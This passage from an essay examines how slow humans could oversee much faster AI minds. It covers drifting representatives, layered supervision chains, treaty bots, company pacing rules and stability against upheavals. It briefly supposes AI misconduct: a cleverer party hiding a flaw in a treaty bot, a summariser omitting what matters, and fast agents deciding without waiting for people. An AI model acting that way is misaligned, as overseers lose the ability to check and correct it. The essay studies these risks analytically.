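Even a very good representative would make many mistakes. Suppose it makes ten important decisions per subjective year, and the people it represents would approve of 99% of them. At *s* = 1,000 it would make 100 bad decisions per clock year, and at *s* = 1,000,000 it would make 100,000. To make only one a year, it would need an error rate of one in 10,000 at the lower speed and one in ten million at the higher.

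A representative closes the control gap between people and the fast society, but because it thinks just as fast, it creates another between people and itself. It could come to share the views of the minds it spends its time with, as diplomats sometimes do. People could limit this by restarting it every morning from the same saved state, but at *s* = 1,000,000 its views would still have the equivalent of 2,700 years to change each day.

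People would therefore need good reason to trust the representative before switching it on. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. If both sides build the bot together, the cleverer side might hide a flaw in it that the other can't find. They suggest that the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated one could inspect it. With humans and fast minds, people would build the representative and the machines would check it for tricks. This works only if people can still build a capable enough representative without the machines' help.

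### Slow rules over faster ones

Human institutions already work at several speeds. Sandberg describes layers that run from constitutions, which change slowly, up through laws, policies and social norms to fashions, which change fastest. The slow layers let people observe and control the fast ones. If two neighbouring layers become disconnected, that control is lost. He thinks this may have contributed to the financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial products.

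A mixed society could extend the arrangement downwards. If a group can supervise another that thinks up to ten times faster, people could supervise officials at *s* = 10, who could supervise others at *s* = 100, and so on. It would take three steps to reach *s* = 1,000 and six to reach *s* = 1,000,000. Nobody would have to control anything more than ten times faster than themselves, so this design deals with the control gap better than a single representative would.

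But the chain fails if any link fails. If each link has a 95% chance of holding for a year, there is an 86% chance that all three hold and a 74% chance that all six do. Several separate chains would be safer, provided that they didn't all run on copies of the same model.

The top layer would also have to last a very long time for members of the bottom layer. Americans have amended their constitution about once every nine years, or 27 times since 1789. For members at *s* = 1,000, that would be once every 9,000 years, and at *s* = 1,000,000, once every nine million. A constitution for such a society could set out little more than who has rights, who may decide and how to change the rules. The fast layers would determine what those provisions meant in practice.

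*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn broad principles into rules that a machine can follow. In its example of a care robot, lawyers, ethicists, users and others start from a principle such as respect for autonomy, choose something observable to stand for it, such as whether the person agrees to a call for help, and write a rule around that.

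Software then checks whether any of the rules conflict. One of the robot's rules was to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another was to make no call for four minutes after a fall if the person refused help. If the smoke alarm went off just after the refusal, the robot could not obey both. The software found this conflict before such an emergency happened.

Checks like this could keep pace with very fast rule-making, and the two-minute limit makes sense however fast a member thinks, because that doesn't change how fast a fire burns. Calinescu and colleagues can also test whether a set of rules is too weak, but only against harms that people have listed. Like a circuit breaker, the test therefore leaves the deliberation gap open for new harms.

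### Keeping the work understandable

The law could also require fast parties to act in ways that slow ones can follow. Some evidence suggests that predictability helps even when nobody explains anything. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach a crossing and each wants to go first. The players could change speed but not talk. The 3,456 encounters went best when it became clear early who would yield. When that stayed uncertain until late, the players tended to crash.

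Yang, Liu and colleagues then had five language models replace one of the players at key moments in recorded games. Without special instructions, the models did badly. Some took more risks than people, and others were too timid. All five did better when the researchers told them to make the outcome predictable, to balance the other side's insistence or willingness to yield, and to notice who had the natural advantage. For live games, the researchers had to train small, quick programs on these principles because language models took too long to respond. One such program scored nearly four times as much as the standard strategy and 43% more than pairs of people.

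So machines can learn to be easy to deal with. But a year of a fast society's politics has far more possible outcomes than a road crossing, which has only a few and takes seconds. A person reading full-time gets through about 115,000 words a day, so a single mind at *s* = 1,000 could report on each of its own days in 115 words, enough for a decent summary. At *s* = 1,000,000, it would have about one word for every nine of its days.

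Summaries of summaries could make up some of the difference, but whoever writes them decides what to leave out, so a duty of clarity depends on an honest summariser. The duty alone also doesn't stop fast agents from deciding without waiting, as Relic's agents sometimes did.

Sandberg warns that a government under pressure to be fast may come to prefer routine decisions with clear criteria to slow, messy ones that need judgement, because the routine ones are easier to automate and explain. People might then understand every rule and still live under a much poorer kind of government.

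### What AI companies ask of their agents

AI companies have begun to write rules for AIs that work faster than people. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to make its work easy for people to oversee.

Anthropic's approach to pacing is a compromise. Stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Anthropic asks Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and getting on with other work in the meantime, or making choices that people can easily reverse. It asks for more caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. Claude has to recognise those moments itself, so how well the rule works depends on Claude's judgement.

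OpenAI set a firmer limit in a 2025 revision of its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for its models' behaviour. An agent that works independently needs an agreed scope, including a time when it must stop unless somebody renews its permission. A timer is easy to check and needs no judgement from the agent. But it runs on clock time, so a one-day limit would give a mind at *s* = 1,000 nearly three years of thought. OpenAI would have to shorten its timers as its agents got faster.

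Anthropic's November 2026 account emphasises shared records for teams of agents. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem used a map to coordinate their work, and such a record can also show people how far the work has got. Whether people could use it to object in time would depend on how quickly the agents moved on.

Companies wrote these rules for agents that write perhaps 20 to 30 times faster than people speak and that mostly work on assigned tasks. Each company's rules bind only its own agents. A rival could skip the pauses, so the rules would eventually need to become law, as the rules about trading halts did in financial markets.

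### Eight hundred upheavals in a lifetime

Each design so far assumes that the institution survives, which Bostrom and Shulman doubt. Wars, revolutions and seizures of property have interrupted human societies throughout history. If they happened just as often in the subjective time of much faster minds, a human would live through an implausible number of them.

Bostrom and Shulman give no figures, but suppose that a society has one upheaval every 100 subjective years.

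| Speedup factor | Time between upheavals | Upheavals in an 80-year human life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 53 minutes | 800,000 |

If people had a 1% chance of losing everything in each upheaval, their chance of getting through 800 of them would be about 0.03%. A 90% chance would require a risk of no more than about one in 7,600 per upheaval.

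Some upheavals, such as crop failures and invasions, would not become more frequent, because they depend on weather and armies, which would still move at their usual speed. But even if 99% of upheavals had causes that stayed slow and only 1% had causes that ran at *s* = 1,000, there would still be about nine in a lifetime. Some upheavals might also have little effect on most people, as a palace coup may hardly affect a distant village if the new rulers want nothing the villagers own.

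Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace" and equally stable economic protections. At *s* = 1,000, one upheaval per calendar century would mean one every 100,000 subjective years, a level of stability no society has come close to achieving. They think AI might make it possible. Exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing a treaty could keep enforcing it for as long as they ran, without dying, retiring or losing interest.

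The danger is that such minds could enforce anything. Bostrom and Shulman's examples include minority rights and the renunciation of war, but also tyranny. Deutsch and Popper would object even to a well-meant version, because it may be impossible to correct a society that nobody can overthrow. Bostrom and Shulman share some of this worry and advise against making many specific, permanent choices early, particularly choices that might remove people's will to reverse them.

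Sandberg's distinction between two kinds of risk clarifies the conflict. A state risk lasts as long as the situation that creates it, such as living with frequent upheavals. A transition risk is run once, when people change the situation, such as by handing enforcement to treaty bots. More preparation makes the transition safer but prolongs exposure to the state risk.

Suppose each upheaval carries a 0.1% risk of disaster for people, and introducing the bots carries a one-time risk of 10%. At *s* = 1,000, the cumulative risk from upheavals would reach 10% after ten and a half years, which leaves reasonable time to improve the bots first. At *s* = 1,000,000, it would reach 10% in less than four days. The faster the society, the more pressure people would feel to accept a permanent settlement they had not had time to think through, which is a good reason to settle the basic protections while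 speeds are still low.

The two aims conflict less if the settlement makes only a few things permanent, such as people's safety, their basic property and a procedure for changing everything else. Under this procedure, anyone could ask a court to immediately suspend a rule that was hurting a person or a fast mind. A change that moved power from one group to another would have to pass two votes several calendar years apart, with a majority of both groups each time.

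At *s* = 1,000, a five-year gap between the votes would be 5,000 subjective years for fast members. Few conspiracies would last that long, and people would have time to see what a proposal meant for them. But fast members with a just claim to more power would have to wait those 5,000 years to get it.
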